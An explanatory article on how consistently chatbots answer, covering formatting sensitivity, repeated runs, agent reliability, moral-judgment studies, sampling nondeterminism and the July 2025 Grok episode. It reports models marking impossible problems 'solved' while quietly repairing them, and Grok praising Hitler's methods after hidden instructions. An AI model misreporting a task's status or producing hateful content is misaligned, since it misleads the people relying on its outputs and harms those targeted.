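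Even a prompt's formatting can affect a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples. Accuracy for Meta's Llama 2 13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models were still sensitive to formatting, and a format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

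That figure is now mainly of historical interest. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three sets of instructions. The first simply asked for the answer, the second described an expert tutor and a method to follow, and the third demanded a single letter. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and none of the eight models showed a significant difference overall. Ku changed the instructions rather than the punctuation or spacing, so the study doesn't directly repeat the 2023 experiment, and a model that gets nearly every question right has little room to vary.

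### The same question again

Chatbots' overall test scores change little from one run to the next. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 82.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 76.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs of an exam on managing software projects, in which each setup's best and worst scores were at most 1.6 points apart.

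Individual answers are less steady. Ku also ran each of the 1,037 law questions five times. The large models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, while two small models did so on only 35% to 45%. Most of the large models were right about 98% of the time, but even they gave at least one differing answer on 5% to 11% of the questions.

Some researchers have tested models from mid to late 2026 repeatedly on the same tasks. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave several models the same 25 difficult mechanics problems three times. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved all 25 in each run. The weaker GPT-6 Sol solved 16 in each run, though not necessarily the same 16. Two runs can get the same score with different answers. In *CatchBench* (2026), models must pick out one step in each of 126 records of AI agents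 at work. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 both scored 45.2% but named different steps in nine records. Two runs of GPT-6 Astra differed on six.

Yang and Wang also found contradictions within single replies. They wrote 30 problems that looked ordinary but were physically impossible, and required each reply to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull. The loads imply that the beam's left end rises by 3.49 mm, but the problem also gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 pointed out the inconsistency, but still marked the problem "solved" after ignoring the gauge and working out the answer for a beam that lifts.

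Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 gave a total of 90 replies to such problems. In 11 of these, about one in eight, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a repaired version of the problem, yet gave the status as "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the flaw. The choice of labels may partly explain this. When the researchers retested four models with the label "flawed" and asked for an explanation of the defect, three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

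### Agents on repeated tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks. There were 165 research tasks from a collection called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026.

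An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. With five runs, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if the results split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists averages from 0.55 to 0.87. At five runs per task, an average of 0.87 means that between about a seventh and a fifth of tasks had mixed outcomes, and an average of 0.55 means that between about half and 70% did.

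Agents of middling accuracy have the most room to be inconsistent. The least accurate agent in the table completed 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, because it nearly always failed. Two agents that completed 66.5% and 71.1% scored lower, at 0.69 and 0.71.

Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' reliability by combining consistency with how well an agent copes with disturbances (including reworded instructions) and how well it predicts its own success. Over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The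 study covers only two collections of tasks, with one set of supporting software for each, so its findings may not hold for agents in general.

### Are newer models more consistent?

On exam questions and mathematics, newer and larger models are clearly more consistent, partly because they are right so often that they rarely have the chance to contradict themselves. Consistency is improving more slowly on obscure facts and on open-ended tasks for agents. Not every new model is an improvement, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, failed on about four times as many reversed comparisons as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

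Negation still makes chatbots less consistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded logic questions and measured how consistently GPT-5.4 answered them. Without step-by-step reasoning, its consistency was 86% on propositional logic (statements joined by words such as "and" and "or") but 50% on nested negations. Reasoning raised the overall consistency of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%. It did not improve GPT-5.4's overall consistency, because a sharp drop on questions about "all" and "some" cancelled the gains elsewhere.

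Another test with negations is harder to interpret. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gave 29 models the same inferences in several question forms. Average accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% on the positive forms, but 29.2% on questions that began "Does it not follow that". Accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 dropped by at least 60 points each. Guessing would score 50%, so the low average suggests that models systematically misread the question. But people often use "Does it not follow that…?" to mean "Surely it follows", and some of the models' answers may fit that reading.

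Thinking can also make a model more accurate but less consistent. *Hob-VL* (2026) tested a version of the Chinese model GLM on 3,000 pairs of yes/no questions written in logical symbols. With thinking on, the share of pairs with two correct answers rose from 39.1% to 45.1%, but the share with conflicting answers also rose, from 18.9% to 36.5%. Accuracy and conflicts can rise together when a model starts to get one question right in pairs where it used to get both wrong.

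Nobody can yet say how often GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 contradict themselves on ordinary factual questions. The figures for these two models come from a few dozen engineering problems and 126 agent records. No one appears to have published results from the reversed-comparison test for any model released after mid-2025, and the newest models Faghih and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

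### Why the rates do not share a scale

Different measures of consistency can give different numbers for the same behaviour. Suppose a chatbot answers every yes/no question correctly in 90% of runs. Its expected pairwise agreement is 0.82, as calculated earlier, and the chance that five runs all agree is 0.59. The Princeton formula gives 0.64 for nine successes in ten. The chatbot's failure rate on reversed comparisons would be close to zero, because its errors are random and do not lean towards yes or no.

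Princeton reports that an error in its original calculation gave a consistency score of 0 to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. After the correction, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36 instead of 0. Consistency scores from the early version of the paper therefore can't be compared with later ones.

Other studies measure how similar replies are instead of counting contradictions. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to measure how similar replies were in meaning. When the same prompt was repeated, GPT-5 scored 0.932 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.968. Two long replies can say mostly the same things and still disagree on one important point, so GPT-5's score does not mean that 6.8% of its replies contradicted each other.

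Which model is most consistent can also depend on the measure. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents that fix software bugs. The number of steps varied least for Claude, at 17.7% compared with 44.9% for Gemini. But Gemini's finished fixes were more alike across runs, scoring 0.42 for similarity compared with Claude's 0.13, partly because Gemini tended to repeat the same commands in loops.

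## Do chatbots hold stable moral views?

Since moral questions usually have no answer key, testers can only check whether a chatbot's verdicts stay the same. The evidence seems mixed. In some studies, a small change in wording reversed a chatbot's advice, but in others, a chatbot's choices among hundreds of outcomes fitted a single scale of values surprisingly well.

### Opposite advice on one dilemma

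The trolley problem is a standard thought experiment in ethics. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the stranger.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT on 14 December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

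The researchers kept three replies of each kind for an experiment but did not report how often each verdict came up, so ChatGPT may have been evenly split or leaned heavily one way. Their questions also left out how the one person would die. Most people treat the switch and bridge cases differently, so some of the disagreement may come from an ambiguous question rather than an unstable view.

The replies still influenced people. A week later, Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents, showed each of them one of the six replies and asked for a verdict on the switch or bridge dilemma. They analysed the answers of the 767 who could afterwards correctly identify both the advisor and the advice. On the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority verdict. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. 80% of the participants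 believed they would have reached the same verdict without it.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) controlled the wording more carefully in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine questions that set self-interest against the common good. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices.

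The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did, and they also favoured answering "no". Suppose an employee asks a chatbot "Should I report my boss?" and, in another session, "Should I keep quiet about my boss?" An adviser with a settled view would say yes to one question and no to the other. A chatbot with a strong bias towards "no" may say it to both, recommending silence in the first session and reporting in the second.

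In the second study, with 474 new participants, the team reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models showed both biases again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study used everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". 404 Media reports that people's answers in this study differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether the question asked about an action or its opposite. The models again showed strong biases in both directions, unlike the people.

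The last study looked for the cause of these biases. Chatbot developers start with a model that has only learned to continue text, then fine-tune it (train it further) to behave as a helpful assistant. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the original model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. At least in this family of models, the biases seem to come from the training that turns the model into a chatbot.

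A bias towards "no" can have several sources, which *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates into stance, position, word and verdict. A "no" might express disapproval of the act, or it might depend more on where "no" appears in the list of options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted the models' judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements could not be upheld. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists several more audits with similar results and treats reliable moral testing as an unsolved problem.

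### Forced answers and free ones

Many tests of values do not let a model decline to answer. The Political Compass Test, for example, asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 statements, then places them on economic and social axes. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier uses of the test on language models and found that most had forced the model to pick one of the listed options. When the team dropped this requirement, the models gave substantively different answers. The answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how it phrased the statement, and they changed again when the models could write freely.

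*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing Rozado's (2024) finding that models lean in the same political direction across a range of questionnaires. This is compatible with Röttger and colleagues' results, since a model could score left of centre on every questionnaire and still change its answers to many individual statements. But if the other questionnaires also force a choice, similar results across them do not show what the model would write when it didn't have to choose.

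In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how much the format of a question alone can change a model's answer. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of the option or its full text. Then they converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

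A difference of 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, where one step is 0.33. It sounds more dramatic when compared with the differences between countries because the countries' averages were close together. Even so, a survey in which layout matters more than nationality can't be used to determine which nation's values a model shares.

Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models to rate them. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (an effect size of 0.770) but almost none on the preference about hierarchy (0.015). Giving the model the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach also mattered for only some values.

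### Where answers hold steady

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable result with a much larger set of questions. They asked GPT-4o and several open models, including Llama 3, 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Each model's answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

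The models were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Röttger and colleagues, since political tests consist mostly of statements that people disagree about. The 165 people in the study were also more consistent on some topics than on others. Models without fine-tuning were more consistent overall, and their consistency did not vary much by topic, which fits Cheung and colleagues' finding that chatbot training introduced biases into Llama.

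Chatbots may answer questions about harming people less predictably than questions about protecting them. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or sex. All nine models favoured some groups over others. Their choices followed consistent patterns in dilemmas about protecting someone, but varied more in dilemmas about harming someone.

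A chatbot's moral advice can also be steady within one version and change in the next. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two most famous dilemmas in ethics became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the number of lives saved. Two dilemmas are weak evidence of a general trend, especially when so many people have discussed them online. Most of the detailed figures in this debate describe models from 2022 to early 2025 and may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

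### Fitting a utility scale to a chatbot's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for stability, arguing that large language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and that these become more coherent as models grow. They inferred how much the models value things from the choices the models make, using a method from economics and psychology.

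The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes. Some were trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some were political, and one was an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes. They then calculated how often the model chose each outcome over the other.

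The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and testing them all would take a lot of computation. The software therefore started with a random selection of pairs, made a first estimate of the scale, and then mostly tested pairs that seemed close on that scale or included outcomes it had rarely compared.

The scale assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how desirable it is. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, called a Thurstonian model, utility is not fixed. It varies from one comparison to the next around an average μ, with variance σ², in the shape of a bell curve. The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability that outcome x beats outcome y is then

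P(x beats y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

The top of the fraction is the gap between the two averages, and the bottom is the combined noise. The function Φ converts this ratio into a probability, so a ratio of 0 gives 0.5 and larger positive ratios give probabilities closer to 1. A computer adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted probabilities match the observed shares as closely as possible. The researchers then check the scale against comparisons they held back from the fitting.

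The formula allows a perfectly orderly scale to produce contradictory answers, as this table shows.

| Gap between averages ÷ combined noise | Chance that the better outcome wins | Expected contrary answers in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31 |
| 1 | 84% | 16 |
| 2 | 98% | 2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Mazeika and colleagues fitted such scales to 23 models and found that the scales fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1% of sets of three options, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

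### What coherence does and does not establish

A good fit means that one list of numbers can summarise a large set of choices and predict others of the same kind, so the answers aren't random noise. It doesn't show that the values are good, since a coherent ranking can be monstrous, or that the choices have anything to do with values. If a program always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility scale would fit them perfectly.

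Mazeika and colleagues also report evidence that the alphabet program could not match. They offered models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, a lottery's utility was closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predict some answers to questions that don't offer a choice between A and B, but fail to predict many others.

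They could also predict the utilities from the numbers inside the model while it processed a description of an outcome, and this was easier with larger models. This suggests that the model holds information about how an outcome ranks, but it does not prove that this information causes the model's choices.

The low rate of circles is weaker evidence of stable views than it looks, because most of the comparisons were probably easy. Three outcomes picked at random might be a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike, which are easy to rank without a circle. If a chatbot chose at random on 4% of triples and consistently on the other 96%, the overall rate would be only 1%. Chatbots could therefore be quite erratic on close moral choices without raising the overall rate much.

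### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely repeated results of *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues compared outcomes in which different numbers of people from various countries are saved, and they fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, b is the utility of saving one life and a measures how much the utility grows with N. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. To find the exchange rate between two countries, the researchers work out how many lives in one have the same utility as a given number in the other.

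By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and would value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A post sharing *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a similar exercise by the blogger Arctotherium, summarises the earlier result as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives about 20 times as much as American ones.

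These ratios are very sensitive to the fitted numbers. Suppose, using invented values, that a is 0.5 for two countries and b is 1.15 higher for the second. The exchange rate is then e^(1.15 ÷ 0.5), or about 10 to 1. If the difference in b were 0.35, the rate would be only about 2 to 1. If the difference were still 1.15 but a were 0.25, the rate would be about 100 to 1. In that last case, the model's choices depend less on how many people are saved, but its preference for the second country is no stronger than before. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a weak response to numbers.

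Khan and colleagues made the more basic objection that the original prompts gave GPT-4o no way to treat the lives as equal. They compared the same 11 countries in every pair and in both orders, once with a four-point scale that forced a preference and once with a five-point scale that included "No preference". GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" for 100% of the pairs on the five-point scale.

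They concluded that the answers were "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", meaning that the way of asking had largely created the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright, and that the preference appears only across many choices. On their view, a well-trained chatbot answers "No preference", but forced choices reveal an underlying preference.

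Neither side's evidence settles which answer is the real one. GPT-4o did have a systematic lean when it had to choose, even in Khan and colleagues' own test. If it had chosen at random, all the countries would have come out about equal. But the lean disappeared from its answers when it could give a neutral one, and neither experiment shows that the lean would affect a real decision about lives. "Willing to trade" overstates a ratio that the researchers calculated from fitted curves. Khan and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they tested one model on this point and averaged its ratings instead of recalculating the exchange rates.

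The original prompt's wording also leaves doubt about what the answers mean. The model has to choose which of two observations about the state of the world it would prefer, but nothing in the prompt indicates that choosing one group means letting the other die. The model could therefore be ranking two pieces of good news, which is a different moral question from deciding who lives.

### Can both bodies of evidence be right?

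The studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Those that found instability mostly tested whether particular answers changed. *Utility Engineering* used averages over many answers, which removes much of the variation the other studies were designed to detect.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. It answered "A", the first option, whether the money or the car was listed first. A user who asked once in each order would see a flat contradiction. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. This pattern is sensible, since GPT-4o was nearly indifferent somewhere around $3,000, and close to that point the order of the options decided its answer.

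Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose. As evidence, they report that the utility scale fits much better when they average over both orders, which counts such pairs as ties. Averaging would also improve the fit if the model just had a bias towards the letter A that decided close cases, so this evidence is not conclusive. (In Claude 3.5 Sonnet the bias was towards B.) The distinction hardly matters to someone reading a single answer, because under either explanation the letter is weak evidence of how the model compares the outcomes.

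Averaging also helps to explain why two studies seem to disagree about labels. Oh and Demberg found that new labels changed the judgements. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed highly correlated across several sets of labels, seven languages, typing errors, rephrased questions and long passages of unrelated programming text, but they had averaged over both orders before comparing. The correlation would also stay high even if many neighbouring outcomes changed places, because the list runs from a kayak to the end of civilisation.

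Averages do not resolve everything, because none of those variations gave the model a neutral option and so could not have revealed what Khan and colleagues found. The evidence supports a modest kind of stability, in which a chatbot's tendencies persist across many questions of the same form, but not a single set of values that appears however the question is asked.

### One answer to an extreme dilemma

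A question about whether to kill many people combines several conditions under which these studies found moral answers least stable. It is about harm, it often allows only two answers, and users can phrase it so that either "yes" or "no" means killing.

A single reply is not enough to tell which row of the table above it came from. If a chatbot approves of a mass killing once, the two options may be nearly tied for it, so the next run could easily go the other way. The chatbot may instead refuse almost always, and the reply was a rare exception. With a gap of three times the noise, a contrary answer would turn up about once in 740 runs, which is not very rare for a product with millions of users. The chatbot may also approve nearly every time. Some of these possibilities are much more worrying than others, and to tell them apart a tester has to repeat the question, reverse its wording and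 allow a refusal.

A number in a chatbot's reply is no more informative than a yes or no. When Grok put its limit for saving Elon Musk at about half of humanity, it generated that figure as part of one piece of text. Nobody had estimated it from a large set of choices, as they would to measure an exchange rate. Even a rate estimated that way would describe only the model's answers, which may not predict what it would do.

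## Why can the same prompt get opposite answers?

One reason is that a chatbot draws each token at random, according to probabilities. Those probabilities can also vary slightly with the server's workload, and the operator may have changed something the user cannot see. Each cause has a remedy, but most of the remedies are expensive or out of an ordinary user's reach.

### How the software draws a word

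Before each token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(yᵢ ÷ T) ÷ [e^(y₁ ÷ T) + e^(y₂ ÷ T) + …]

Here yᵢ is the score of token i, e is about 2.718 and T is the temperature. Suppose an answer can only begin with "No", which scores 4, or "Yes", which scores 1. At temperature 1, the chance of "Yes" is e¹ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹), or 2.7 ÷ 57.3 = 4.7%. A lower temperature widens the gap between the scores, and a higher one narrows it. The last column shows the same calculation for two nearly equal scores.

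| Temperature | Chance of "Yes" if the scores are 4 and 1 | Chance of "Yes" if the scores are 4 and 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 45% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 48% |

A tester who sent the first prompt 1,000 times at temperature 1 would expect about 47 replies to begin with "Yes". Halving the temperature would cut that to two or three but hardly affect the near-tie. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

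Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens with a setting called top-p. At 0.99, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 99% and ignores the rest. In the example at temperature 0.5, "No" has a probability of 99.75% on its own, so "Yes" could never appear. With top-p at 0.999, "Yes" would appear about once in 400 runs. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that in 2025 the company lowered the default for developers from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models.

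Lowering the temperature reduces contradictions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models that grade other models' answers. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped fell from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one question it was still 50%.

Lowering the temperature can make answers worse. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1, because lower settings may cause loops or poorer reasoning. Changing the temperature is also becoming harder. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that the setting has no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models or on DeepSeek's R1. Most chat apps don't offer the setting.

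Temperature 0 can also hide how close two answers were. In the example above, every reply would begin with "No", so the chatbot would seem to have a settled view even though "Yes" scored almost as high.

### How one word commits the rest

Each drawn token becomes part of the context, so a "Yes" makes words that fit a yes more probable, and the reply will usually go on to argue for yes. In the example, about one run in 21 would start with "Yes", even though the question and the model are the same in every run.

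The verdict in such a reply helped produce the reasons, so the reasons don't independently support it. A chatbot can therefore defend opposite answers equally fluently, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the Ajay River and the Argentine salt flat.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can consider both sides first. But they also generate this reasoning token by token, and an early difference can change what follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny rounding differences near the start can lead to different chains of thought and change the final accuracy.

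Longer replies have more places to diverge. If each token had a 1% chance of not being the most probable one, a 100-token reply would have a 63% chance of containing at least one less probable token. Most of these would be harmless synonyms. But Atil and colleagues found that, even at temperature 0, models with longer outputs were less consistent across repeated runs, both in their wording and in the options they chose.

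The simplest protection is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If "Yes" has a 4.7% chance in each run, it will be the majority answer in only about one of every 1,000 sets of five runs. This takes five times as much computing and does little when the answers are closely split. If "Yes" has a 40% chance in each run, it will still be the majority answer 32% of the time.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

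The repeated runs at temperature 0 showed that removing the random draw does not guarantee identical replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining differences to the order in which computers add numbers.

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding each of the other two fours gives the same result, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1,000 and 8, which add up to 1,008, rounded to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order of addition.

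Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results were identical to the last digit. This showed that the changing order is at most partly due to the chip's many units working at once and finishing at unpredictable times, which had been a common explanation.

To save time, servers process different users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with demand. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two processing units. If the batch contains one request, the chip splits its sum in half so that both units have work, then combines the halves. If the batch contains four requests, each unit adds up whole sums from one end to the other. The scores behind a user's reply can therefore shift slightly because other people sent messages at the same time.

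Such small shifts matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in four small open models while other prompts ran alongside. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, but those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. At temperature 0, then, rounding would not make a model pick a "Yes" that scores 1 over a "No" that scores 4. But it could change which of two nearly tied, harmless words the model picks earlier in the reply, and that might change the verdict.

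Thinking Machines Lab sent Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, counting any difference in wording. The most common reply appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was not a contradiction.

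Atil and colleagues had measured the effect on test scores a year earlier. On some tasks, a model's best and worst scores in ten runs at temperature 0 were 5 to 15 percentage points apart. Their better-known figure, a gap of up to 70%, compares the share of questions that at least one of the ten runs got right with the share that all ten got right, not the scores of two actual runs. On college mathematics, those shares were 75% and 3% for the open model Mixtral, and 88% and 44% for GPT-4o. These models are now old, and the team could only guess at the cause because other companies ran the servers. But when they ran a small Llama 3 model on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding it up, its replies were identical every time, which fits the later explanation.

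The remedy is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts about Feynman were identical. But the change also slowed the server down, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Other measurements suggest a larger slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests in progress, only one of which needed a repeatable reply. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method, which fills each batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes. In their test, one step of generation took 19.4 milliseconds with no remedy, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with the dummy entries. Their guarantee of repeatable replies no longer holds if the hardware or software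 changes.

People who run open models themselves can already use a fixed order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes it as an option in the serving program SGLang. In a chat app, the operator decides whether to use it, and has to weigh repeatable replies against serving more customers with the same chips.

### What the user cannot see

Two identical messages may also reach different models, or the same model with different contexts. One product name can cover several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a program called a router to send some messages to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Users can avoid being switched between models by choosing one, where the product allows it, though this can mean slower answers or a higher price.

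Operators also replace models without changing their names. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

Developers can often request a dated version of a model. This avoids unannounced changes, but they also miss improvements, and they can use the version only until the operator withdraws it. The label on a reply may not identify the version. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) recorded the model name returned with each of 200 replies per service on 1 September 2026. Mistral's replies were all labelled "mistral-large-latest", which would not reveal a change of version.

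Stored memory can give the same question a different context for different users. A chatbot may process its notes on one user's politics or profession along with that user's question, while another user's question comes with different notes or none. Switching memory off removes this difference, but users then have to repeat any background they want the chatbot to consider.

A chatbot that searches the web can answer the same prompt differently from day to day because the text it finds changes. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation of two faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and picked up a viral meme about its having called itself "MechaHitler", so a notorious earlier answer became a source for new ones. When users asked "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the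 system prompt and, in a note there reported by The Decoder (2025), promised to fix the model itself. Turning search off would remove this cause of differing answers but leave the chatbot without recent information.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The MechaHitler meme came from an episode a few days earlier that shows how much hidden instructions can matter. Grok has a private chat service and an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies publicly to users who tag it. On 8 July, a user asked this account which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people. Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps, and said this was effective.

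By about six that evening, US Eastern time, the account was condemning "Nazism and Hitler unequivocally", according to Czopek's PolitiFact article *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). The account gave opposite verdicts on Hitler on the same day, though in response to different prompts.

xAI later blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, the update added a set of obsolete instructions for interpreting users' posts and stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI said that it had experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible, and Willison quotes the three lines that it identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post, and the third to reply "just like a human"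 and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to match the tone of a thread, even when the thread contained hate speech and Grok should have refused. The company also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, Grok's post attributing the fault to "an earlier model iteration" was wrong.

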